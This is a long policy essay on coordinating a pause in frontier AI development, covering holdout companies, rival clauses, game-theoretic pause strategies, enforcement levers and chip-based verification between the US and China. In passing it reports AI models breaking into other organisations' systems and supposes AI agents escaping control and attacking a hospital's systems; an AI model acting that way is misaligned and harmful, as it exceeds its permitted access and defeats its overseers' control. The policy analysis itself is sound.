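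European law leaves more room for a safety argument than American law does. Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. On this basis, the Commission in 1999 approved an agreement among manufacturers of nearly all the washing machines sold in the EU to stop making the least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit as well as lower electricity bills. AI developers would have to show that a pause prevented a disaster that had not happened, which is harder than measuring how much electricity a washing machine uses.

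## What if a less cautious company refuses to join?

An antitrust exemption would let developers agree to a pause but would not require them to. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, it warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Every developer can say this about another, so it matters whether outsiders can tell which ones are less cautious.

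### Can outsiders measure caution?

The most detailed attempt came from Stelling and colleagues in December 2025. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

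The median governance score was only 20 per cent, although a company that copied the best practice would have scored 75. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive in charge of risk. A low score on governance is better evidence that a company isn't trying than a low score on risk analysis, because analysing the risks of frontier AI may need new science and appointing a risk officer doesn't.

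The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, covers more than companies' published policies. Outside experts grade companies on more than 30 indicators in six areas, including current harms and openness with information. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba got a D−.

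Both exercises put Anthropic first, and the index shows a clear gap between the top three and the rest. These rankings are weaker evidence of how a company will behave under pressure. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and they warn that a documented commitment may not match practice. Two months after they published, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. By the end of August, models from the top two companies in the index had broken into other organisations' systems. Companies with worse grades may have had similar incidents and not looked for them.

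Much of what matters also happens outside companies' safety policies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi (thezvi) recounts an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's evidence against Anthropic included computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on using AI to speed up its own research. Amodei's evidence in its favour included strict filters on biological questions, support for export controls and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. A score for Anthropic's safety framework would not cover most of the evidence on either side.

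A rating would be more useful for a pause if it recorded what each company did when caution put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That would count in Anthropic's favour, though the size of the lead is the company's own estimate.

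### What the reluctant companies say

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues that companies already have reason to fix unsafe models. This is true of many faults. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains and may leave, so the company has reason to act without a treaty. But the incentive is weak when the harm is rare or falls on strangers. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophe probably wouldn't affect Meta's sales until the catastrophe happened. Customers also can't complain about a model that the company uses only internally.

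Musk later qualified his three-word endorsement of Amodei, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reported. Outsiders can easily check a limit on release. But a developer that kept using the withheld model internally would appear to have paused while its lead grew.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, sounds more willing. Asked in a January 2026 interview whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country paused, he replied "I think so". Shapira, in *Special Report*, doubts whether he speaks for the whole company, because Sébastien Krier, one of its policy leads, later replied with a mocking cartoon to a post on X that supported a coordinated global slowdown. Google also kept releasing models through the autumn. Zvi, in *AI #195*, lists Hydrogen and Neon, which followed Gemini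 4 Argon, among the new models of mid-November.

OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models that month, so nobody had met Hassabis's condition, and Google's releases don't show that it is less cautious than its rivals. They do show why conditional support is hard to interpret. Until all its rivals pause, a company that would join them behaves exactly like one that would never pause.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, object on different grounds. They argue that openness lets more people inspect a model, spreads its benefits and keeps a few companies from controlling it. The Fable 5 order strengthened their case, because a decision made in Washington cut off customers around the world from a model for 18 days. A hospital in Kenya running its own copy of an open model would have kept its access. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder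 of the Ethereum blockchain, expresses sympathy for open-weight developers in China and elsewhere. He thinks it is natural to want something so important to prosperity to be shared among all humanity.

Nobody can recall published model weights, and users can train the safeguards out of them. Zvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't prevent catastrophes if it lets anyone publish any model, whatever the government learns about it. That seems right for models above some level of capability, but not for the weaker ones that make up most open releases.

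Open models also limit how long a pause by other companies stays useful. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models, are six to seven months behind American ones. If they kept up their pace, anyone could download a model as capable as the paused American ones about seven months into an American pause. Catching up would probably take longer, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

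### How one refusal can lower everyone's safeguards

A company that refuses to join may overtake a more cautious one, and it can also lead the cautious company to weaken its own safeguards. Several safety frameworks contain a rival clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor proceeds without comparable ones.

- **OpenAI.** Under its April 2025 framework, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system "without comparable safeguards". It must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival.
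- **Google DeepMind.** Its February 2025 framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Its own adoption of them "may depend on" whether other developers do the same.
- **Meta.** Its February 2025 framework has no explicit clause about rivals, but its highest risk level applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model arguably isn't unique.

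Anthropic's current policy has a similar exception. The reasoning behind all these exceptions is that safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another.

Whether that is true depends on how attackers choose between companies. Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests a year. Three cautious companies each receive 300 and block 95 per cent of them, while a holdout receives 100 and blocks half. In total, 95 requests succeed. Now suppose the cautious companies use their rival clauses and block only 60 per cent. They still block a larger share than the holdout, but 410 requests succeed, more than four times as many.

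If every attacker had already gone to the holdout, 500 requests would have succeeded both before and after the change, and the clauses would have done no harm. Real attackers are probably somewhere in between. Many use whatever model they already pay for, and only the more determined ones look for another. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent the change in the first case, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

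One company's use of its clause can also trigger another's. The holdout's release lets OpenAI relax its safeguards. Google DeepMind can then cite two competitors with weaker protection, and Meta can cite two models that make its own less "unique". Each company could follow its own policy while safeguards weakened across the industry. Stelling and colleagues add that most frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" for decisions like pausing, so outsiders would struggle to show that a company had relaxed its safeguards too far.

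The reasoning behind rival clauses fails for loss of control. A careless competitor may make it pointless to refuse an attacker's request, but it doesn't make a company's own model any less likely to escape. If the holdout runs a 1 per cent risk of losing control of its model and a cautious company relaxes until it runs the same risk, the public faces a risk of almost 2 per cent. Developers should therefore at least confine these clauses to misuse. They could also make any relaxation expire after a fixed time and let an outside evaluator confirm what the rival has done.

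### Should one company stop first?

Fear of a holdout leads some people to conclude that no company should stop alone. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued this in autumn 2026 in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", a position he attributes to some campaigners. Zvi quotes him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* as saying that SURA holds that companies worried about AI must stop whatever their rivals do, that their worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if others race on.

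Alexander does not oppose pausing in general. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter of a negotiated pause grows exasperated with an opponent who keeps answering as though the pause were unilateral. A negotiated global pause is also his first choice, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it will probably fail, and that the world would then depend on Plan C:

1. Developers that take safety seriously race and widen their lead over the others.
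2. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a dangerous way, they pause together.
3. They use their lead to make one system as safe as they can.
4. They release it just before the less careful developers catch up.

If the careful companies have already stopped and their worried staff have left, nobody can carry out Plan C. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and thinks a really good version of the plan would work more than 90 per cent of the time. Zvi, who disagrees with much of the essay, accepts that preparing for Plan A's failure makes sense.

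Plan C depends on having a lead to use, and that lead may be very small. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month. Oliver Habryka told Alexander he found it wild to expect one group to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence even in six to twelve months. Vitalik objects that Plan C is in practice the same as the nationalist argument for beating China, since in both cases people race because they believe they are the good side. If every developer reasoned this way, they would all race and none would have a lead to use.

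Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to Alexander on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), which accuses him of attacking the weakest form of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading developer stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities research too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. It moves staff to safety and products instead of dismissing them. If others don't pause in response, it resumes training.

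#### Testing both against the payoffs

In the opening section's prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival races gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing too, so Alexander is right that a permanent pause is a bad choice if the rival will never follow. In the stag hunt, a rival that sees the other company pause gets 3 by pausing too and only 2 by racing, so a visible first move can turn a race neither company wants into a joint pause.

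A company doesn't know which kind of rival it has. Suppose the race lasts ten months, the payoffs apply to each month, and a willing rival takes one month to follow. Company A's totals are then:

| What A does | Rival follows | Rival never follows |
|---|---|---|
| Races throughout | 10 | 10 |
| Stops for good | 27 | 0 |
| Stops, but resumes after a month if the rival hasn't followed | 27 | 9 |

Stopping for good is better than racing only if the rival is more than 37 per cent likely to follow. A conditional pause is better than racing if that likelihood is above about 6 per cent, because A loses only one month if the rival doesn't follow.

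These numbers favour Irving, but they assume that A can resume where it left off. If losing a month halves what A gets for the rest of the race, a failed attempt leaves it with 4.5 instead of 9, and the rival must be at least about 24 per cent likely to follow for the attempt to be worthwhile. If five companies must all follow and each is independently 50 per cent likely to do so, the chance of success is 3 per cent, which is too low even for the original version. Fewer companies may be enough at first, since Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier. In that case, each would mainly be waiting for the other.

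Unlike a company that stops for good, one that pauses conditionally can also threaten to resume, which can persuade a rival to pause when it would otherwise keep racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that races for a month while the other company pauses gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get by pausing too. If the other company then resumes, both get 1 in every later month instead of 3. The rival gains 1 once and loses 2 every month afterwards, so it does better by pausing, unless the race is nearly over or one month is enough to win it.

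Irving's plan is weakest after a month, when the company has to judge whether its rivals have followed. The evidence will be ambiguous. One rival might have stopped large training runs but not smaller experiments, and another might have adopted Musk's version and stopped only releases. Alexander thinks it is easier to get companies to promise a pause that depends on others. Irving objects that such a promise also obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which he doubts companies tend to do. An embedded evaluator at each developer would help in both cases. A public offer to stay paused if rivals join in also risks being treated as an illegal invitation to collude.

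Still, a conditional pause that has begun is much better evidence of good faith than a promise to join one later. Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, dismissed Anthropic's June statement as rhetoric that required no sacrifice, and Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. Both are too quick to assume bad faith, but Anthropic had given up nothing by making the promise, whereas a company following Irving's plan loses a month first.

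Anthropic's November delay did not test his idea, because it covered only pretraining and its length did not depend on what others did. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI responded the same day by calling for common industry standards, so that companies that take longer over safety aren't put at a disadvantage. OpenAI also said its own September pause had hurt it competitively. Neither company asked the other to match a specific stop by a specific date, though they would lose little by trying.

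Lifland wants the US government to follow similar logic. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate, and resume slowly if China insists on racing.

### How to bring in a company that still refuses

Some companies may not follow anyone's example. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that only a law could make the whole industry comply. Other means differ in speed and in which companies they reach.

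| Means | Who must act | How fast it works | Which developers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Congress, then an agency | Months or years to pass, then days | Small developers, foreign ones and anyone using weights already published |
| Cloud conditions | Cloud companies or the government | Days or weeks | Owners of their own data centres |
| Chip conditions | Chipmakers or the government | Months or years | Developers that already have enough chips |
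| Government purchasing | White House and federal departments | Weeks | Developers that sell little to the government |
| Liability and insurance | Courts, legislatures and insurers | Years | Developers that could never pay for the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Legislatures, then employees | Years to pass, then days | Developers whose staff support the race |
| Staff and customers | Employees, recruits and buyers | Days to years | Developers with loyal staff and free models |

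#### Licensing

Licensing is the only one of these means that could directly forbid a training run at every large American developer. The FRONTIER Act, which Democratic Representative Lori Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in summer 2026, would go part of the way. According to Zvi, it would create an emergency shutdown power and a licensing scheme for developers with very large revenue and AI spending.

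The act also has two weaknesses as a way to bring in a holdout. It would not require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level, so a reckless developer could comply and carry on. And a single official at the Commerce Department would enforce it, while states would permanently lose the power to act, so nobody else could step in if that official sympathised with the holdout.

The government can act fast once it has the power. Zvi writes in *AI #173* that the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 arrived at 5:23 on a Friday afternoon. But he thinks it had the wrong target, because the alleged flaw amounted to asking the model to fix insecure code, and rival models could easily find the same weaknesses. Without an agreed standard, officials may use this power against whichever company has annoyed them.

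#### Cloud services and chips

A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, so it could enforce a pause by making compliance a condition of service. But this works best on the developers that have already called for pacing. Anthropic and OpenAI depend heavily on other companies' data centres, while Google, Meta and Musk's company own much of what they need. Google and Microsoft also sell cloud services while building their own AI, so they might welcome an excuse to cut off a competitor. Cloud companies that agreed to enforce a pause together would face an antitrust claim unless a law required them to do so.

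Restricting the supply of chips would affect everyone who is still expanding, including companies with their own data centres. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years in which chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips could even be restricted to approved models.

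This would let companies keep serving customers, so it should cost much less than shutting everything down. Its main weakness is that it doesn't cover chips already in use. A holdout with 200,000 of them could keep training until they wore out, and would face less competition from anyone who had planned to buy more. The rule would have to cover existing chips too, or it would reward whoever had bought the most before it began. Chipmakers would have little reason to adopt it voluntarily, since their best customers want training chips.

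#### Government purchasing

The federal government could refuse to buy from a developer that stayed outside a pause, and it would not need a new law to start. This would affect Musk's AI company more than most, because its owner, SpaceX, earns a great deal from NASA and the Pentagon. It would matter much less to Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising.

The government has already used purchasing to put pressure on an AI developer. Early in 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the government ordered that its systems stop using Anthropic's models. According to Zvi's *AI #159*, the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow some of them. Anthropic went to court, claiming that the government was retaliating against protected speech. The case shows that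 purchasing can put pressure on a company quickly, but that officials may use it to punish restraint rather than encourage it.

#### Liability and insurance

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would give a holdout the same reason for caution as anyone else, without a regulator having to predict which model was dangerous, but only for harm the company could afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million a year, which gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have.

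Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, since an insurer would charge in advance for the risk and could demand inspections. Under American nuclear law, plant operators must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than one operator's policy covers, all of them contribute. A similar pool for AI would give cautious developers a financial interest in a holdout's safety. They would also want a say in who could join, and if an insurer refused to cover a company, that could have the same effect as denying it a licence.

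Insurers would find it hard to price a disaster whose probability experts dispute so widely. They could still insure smaller harms, such as cyberattacks, where claims would build up a record. But money cannot compensate anyone for human extinction, so neither liability nor insurance gives a company much extra reason to avoid it. Both also do little to influence a company whose leaders sincerely think the danger is imaginary, although an insured company would still have to pay the premium.

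#### Whistleblowers

Staff are often the first to know that a company has broken a pause. If 50 employees know about a secret training run and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92 per cent. If only ten know, it is about 40 per cent. Legal protection and rewards would make each person more likely to report. The AI Futures Project thinks that with harsh enough penalties, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies use their computing power.

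California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer in another department who saw the training run might have less protection, so a pause law should cover contractors and all technical staff. Even with that coverage, a whistleblower can only supply information. If a company openly refuses to join, there is no secret to report, and someone else must have the power to act.

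#### The race to the top

Amodei relies on a gentler kind of pressure, which he calls the "Race to the Top". The idea is that a company shows a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. In his second pacing essay, he says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

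There is some evidence for this. Within about a day of Anthropic promising to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI did the same, and the White House Accord later included outside assessment for other companies. CA23, who criticises Anthropic's strategy at length, accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The method also needs no law and no agreement between rivals.

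Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best current practice is far from adequate. He also wonders how sincere recruits are, since people who want a job at Anthropic learn to praise what it values. Calvin's list includes a remark Anthropic made after the Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei is more moderate in his own essay, where he says in a note that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. If so, Anthropic could give up more of its lead than the remark implies.

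Staff can force a company to change course. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within five days. But they used that power to overrule a board whose formal duty was to put the public ahead of profit. Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream in September. Such resignations may change public opinion more than they change the company, because if worried people leave, the remaining staff are less worried on average.

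The practices that have spread so far are also fairly easy to copy. A company can admit evaluators and publish reports while training at full speed, and doing so may make it more attractive to recruits. If it stopped training, its best researchers might leave for a rival with newer models, and some customers would follow. Competition that encourages a company to be more open could therefore also discourage it from slowing down. A holdout that gives away open-weight models might gain the customers.

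## How could other countries be brought in, and cheating be noticed?

American laws, cloud contracts and pressure from staff cannot stop a developer in Beijing. This partly supports the Trump administration's objection that restraint at home would hand China the lead. The strength of that objection depends on how large the American lead is and how fast a rival could close it.

### Would an American pause hand over the lead?

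Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, close to ChinaTalk's figure, but the gap in computing power is much wider. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a forum for governments and AI developers, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese companies have less computing power because of American export controls, weaker Chinese chips and a shortage of capital. They have responded by getting more out of each chip, for instance by using models that run only part of their network at a time.

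The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a leader who stops has more time than its lead suggests. A follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and it learns less as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. Let a be the speed of the follower's own research, G the gap in capability, and δ the share of the gap that learning closes each month. The gap shrinks by a + δG a month, and the follower catches up after

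T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

If four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up. If only half does, the follower needs a little over eight months. Gan worked backwards to the four-fifths share from the AI Futures Project's 12-month figure rather than measuring it, so the result depends on how much Chinese companies actually learn from American ones.

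He then simulates a pause. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent, mostly because he adopts the AI Futures Project's assumption of 75 per cent for an unrestrained American race. A 12-month American pause in which safety research continues cuts this to 29 per cent, and a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27 per cent. So America could get nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause without China. A longer pause needs China's participation, because China would otherwise overtake America after 12 months. A two-year joint pause cuts the risk to 7 per cent.

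These figures assume that the first country to finish developing top-level AI also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. Without that assumption, the risk is 94 per cent with the American pause and 79 per cent with the two-year joint pause.

In the simulation, two of the AI Futures Project's domestic proposals also make catastrophe more likely if China is racing. A monthly limit on risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, and a delay before developers may use new models for research raises it to 87. Both rules slow American companies most towards the end, when models are most dangerous. Chinese companies then catch up, with models that are equally dangerous, but have by assumption learned only half as much about safety. Reserving 25 per cent of computing power for safety and only 5 per cent for new capabilities spreads the delay more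 evenly and lowers the risk to 41 per cent.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government accepted the proposals that followed Amodei's September essay. Nautilus reported in the autumn that both had refused to slow AI through regulation, and the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" it.

The United States and China did agree to talk about AI. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Axios. Beijing's statement called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November, but by early December the two countries had not agreed to slow AI.

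A channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, the US government could use the channel to tell China quickly that it had not ordered an attack. The channel would not show either side whether the other was still training AI models.

IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to also use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare for verification, meaning checks by outsiders that a party is keeping its promises. IFP also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification technology. This work is a sensible place to start because some of the tools will take years to build, and neither government has to promise a pause before funding them.

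The United States and China set a modest precedent in November 2024, when they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. They gave up little by agreeing, though, and neither can easily check whether the other is keeping the promise.

Some Chinese observers doubt American motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June call for a pause. This is academic comment, not government policy, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably share the suspicion. If both countries froze their computing power at today's levels, the United States would keep an advantage of about five to one. Beijing would probably want something in return for accepting that gap, such as access to the best approved models.

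### How inspectors would check a pause

Verification plans mostly start with chips, because chips are physical objects that few factories can make. Inspectors would count the chips, visit the buildings that hold them, confine large training runs to monitored sites and check what the chips are doing there.

#### Declaring the chips

Each country would declare its AI chips and where they are, and inspectors would compare the list with manufacturers' records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that inspectors could track new chips because few companies can make them or the parts and machines they require. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today because it would be too large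 and complex. If a factory refused to let inspectors track its chips, the countries in the agreement could try to halt its production.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may have left no records. Governments might also stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to declare the ones in military data centres.

Inspectors would have to count a country's chips quite accurately. Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. If a country has 5 million chips and inspectors can't account for 2 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 could be enough to train one.

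#### Inspecting data centres

Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and inspectors could visit declared sites using today's methods. They could look for undeclared sites using satellite images and electricity records. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average.

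Anyone cheating would therefore do better to hide the chips somewhere that already uses a lot of power, such as a military base. Inspectors know how to search a base, but the military may not let them in.

#### Confining large training runs

Countries would then move all large clusters into monitored sites and forbid big training runs anywhere else. They could begin this now, since it mostly requires law and logistics. Small clusters would stay outside these sites, because inspectors can't watch every university laboratory.

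A developer might get round the rule by linking many small clusters over the internet. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that trained models across separate groups of chips and got comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between the groups. If a treaty exempted clusters of up to 100 chips, 1,000 such clusters could together hold enough chips for a frontier training run. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of exempt clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he accepts that a skilled state might disguise it.

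#### Checking what the chips do

This step needs the most development. Most plans would let companies keep running existing models for customers, so inspectors have to distinguish that work from training without reading customers' data or stealing trade secrets. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe several methods:

- **Licences that run out.** A chip counts its operations and stops at a limit until an authority renews its licence. Companies could add this to existing chips through a software update, perhaps within a year, but a determined government might forge licences or disable the counter.
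- **A sealed supervisor.** A second processor, locked in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, watches what it does and issues receipts. Inspectors could add these up to see how much computing went into a model. This would be much harder to cheat, but engineers need several more years to develop it.
- **Limits on connections.** Chips or data centres allow only a few processors to work together at full speed. This could be ready in under a year, but better methods of training across distant clusters are already making it less useful.

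Licences for individual chips don't limit a training run unless somebody adds up the operations they allow. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in less than 12 days. But 100,000 chips could each stay within such a licence and together perform 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold for a frontier model.

Barnett thinks monitoring methods must advance beyond prototypes before they can withstand attacks by a state. Until then, countries could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This is the most reliable check available today, but also the most disruptive, because it stops useful work as well as training.

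### Who would start the pause, and who would judge a breach?

Four proposals use these methods differently.

Aaron Scher and co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty in 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban AI training that uses computing power above a set limit and restrict research that would let developers reach dangerous capabilities below that limit.

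The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, is a scenario for a later pause. As Gan summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and researchers must work openly.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would enforce their limit on training, the Compute Pause Button, through export controls, registers of chips and limits built into the hardware.

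The hardwired pause is the October proposal to replace training chips with inference-only ones, which run existing models. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the pause's length would depend partly on how quickly training methods improve.

| Design | What starts the pause | Who judges a breach |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty | The treaty takes effect | Inspectors report, and member governments decide |
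| Plan A | AI reaches the level of top human experts | Inspectors report, and the two governments presumably decide |
| Compute Pause Button | A training run would exceed the limit | An international oversight body, helped by limits in the chips |
| Hardwired pause | Governments halt production of training chips | Not settled |

Plan A allows six more years of progress after the agreement, but someone has to recognise when AI reaches the chosen level. The MIRI treaty avoids that judgement by stopping earlier, but gives up whatever benefits those years would have brought.

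The Compute Pause Button needs no vote once the limit is set, because chips stop working without a valid licence. But whoever issues the licences could shut down a country's AI during a diplomatic crisis. Finke describes a version in which member states hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would make a halt hard to defy, but every member would have to trust its rivals not to abuse their keys.

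The hardwired pause depends less on watching people. To go far beyond OpenAI's Astra, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Eichengreen and colleagues add that the cheater would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers. In the English version published by Mint, they propose shared scientific sites where researchers could still use training chips openly. Existing training chips would be retired as inference-only ones became available, so countries would need an accurate count of them at the start.

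An extreme form of inference-only chip already exists. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a card from the start-up Taalas with one of Meta's models etched permanently into the silicon. By the company's figures, it runs that model 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200. However, the model is far smaller than a frontier model, and each new model would need a new chip. The need for new chips would matter less during a pause, because models would not go out of date so quickly.

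All these designs depend on governments acting on signs of possible cheating. An unexplained building with a large power supply might be a secret training site or an ordinary data centre whose owner failed to file a form, and the accused country would demand time to explain. Gan's model shows why there may be less time for this each year.

### Why growing computing power helps a cheat

Suppose both countries stop developing more capable models but keep building data centres for customers. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. He assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. A country that starts cheating later would therefore begin with faster research, even though neither country's models have improved.

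The calculation is simplest for equal rivals. Suppose cheating becomes decisive when a secret programme has made as much progress as an unrestrained one would have made in the first year. Research that starts at speed K and doubles in speed every year produces an amount proportional to K × (2ᵂ − 1) in W years. With K set to 1 at the start, the first year produces 1 unit. After a pause of t years, K has grown to 2ᵗ, so the cheat needs W years, where

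2ᵗ × (2ᵂ − 1) = 1, or W = log₂(1 + 2⁻ᵗ).

| Time into the pause | Equal rivals | Rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 7.0 months | 8.6 months |
| 2 years | 3.9 months | 5.7 months |
| 3 years | 2.0 months | Not given |
| 5 years | 16 days | Not given |

Gan reports the figures for the first two years, and the later ones are calculated from his formula. In the last column, the cheat has to catch up with the leader and relies partly on copying, which doesn't speed up as chips accumulate.

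#### How much monitoring would governments pay for?

Gan puts these times into a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets C if both comply, R if they race, and T if it cheats successfully. If inspectors detect the cheating within the w months available, the other country resumes development and both get R.

Inspectors make m findings a month on average, at a cost of c per unit of m to each country. The chance that they miss a cheat for the whole period is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if e^(−mw) × (T − R) is no more than C − R, and countries accept the monitoring only if cm is no more than C − R. Both conditions can hold only if

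(1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] ≤ (C − R)/c.

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that countries will pay for. With Gan's values of C = 2.5, R = 1, T = 3.2 and c = 27, w must be at least 6.9 months. The agreement can last until month 18.9 if the rival is six months behind, but only until month 12.4 if the two are equal.

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement with the weaker rival can last until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the countries never start it. If resuming development after an alarm takes one month, the agreement lasts only 14.8 months. If both countries promise equal safety research and can verify it, cooperation is worth more to each and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

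#### What this means for a five-year pause

Gan's main example is a three-year pause, while Plan A's would last five years. He also tried a six-year pause in a variant with slower AI progress, and the agreement still failed after month 19. The formula for equal rivals puts a cheat's time at 16 days at the end of year five. To deter cheating then, inspectors would have to make about 22 times as many findings a month as at the start, and countries would pay for monitoring only if its cost fell to about a thirteenth of Gan's figure.

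But computing power that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, and the countries could agree to prevent that growth. If they limited the number of chips, the time available would shrink more slowly or not at all, which is a strong argument for combining Plan A with the hardwired pause. Better training methods could still help a cheater, since they have much the same effect as more chips.

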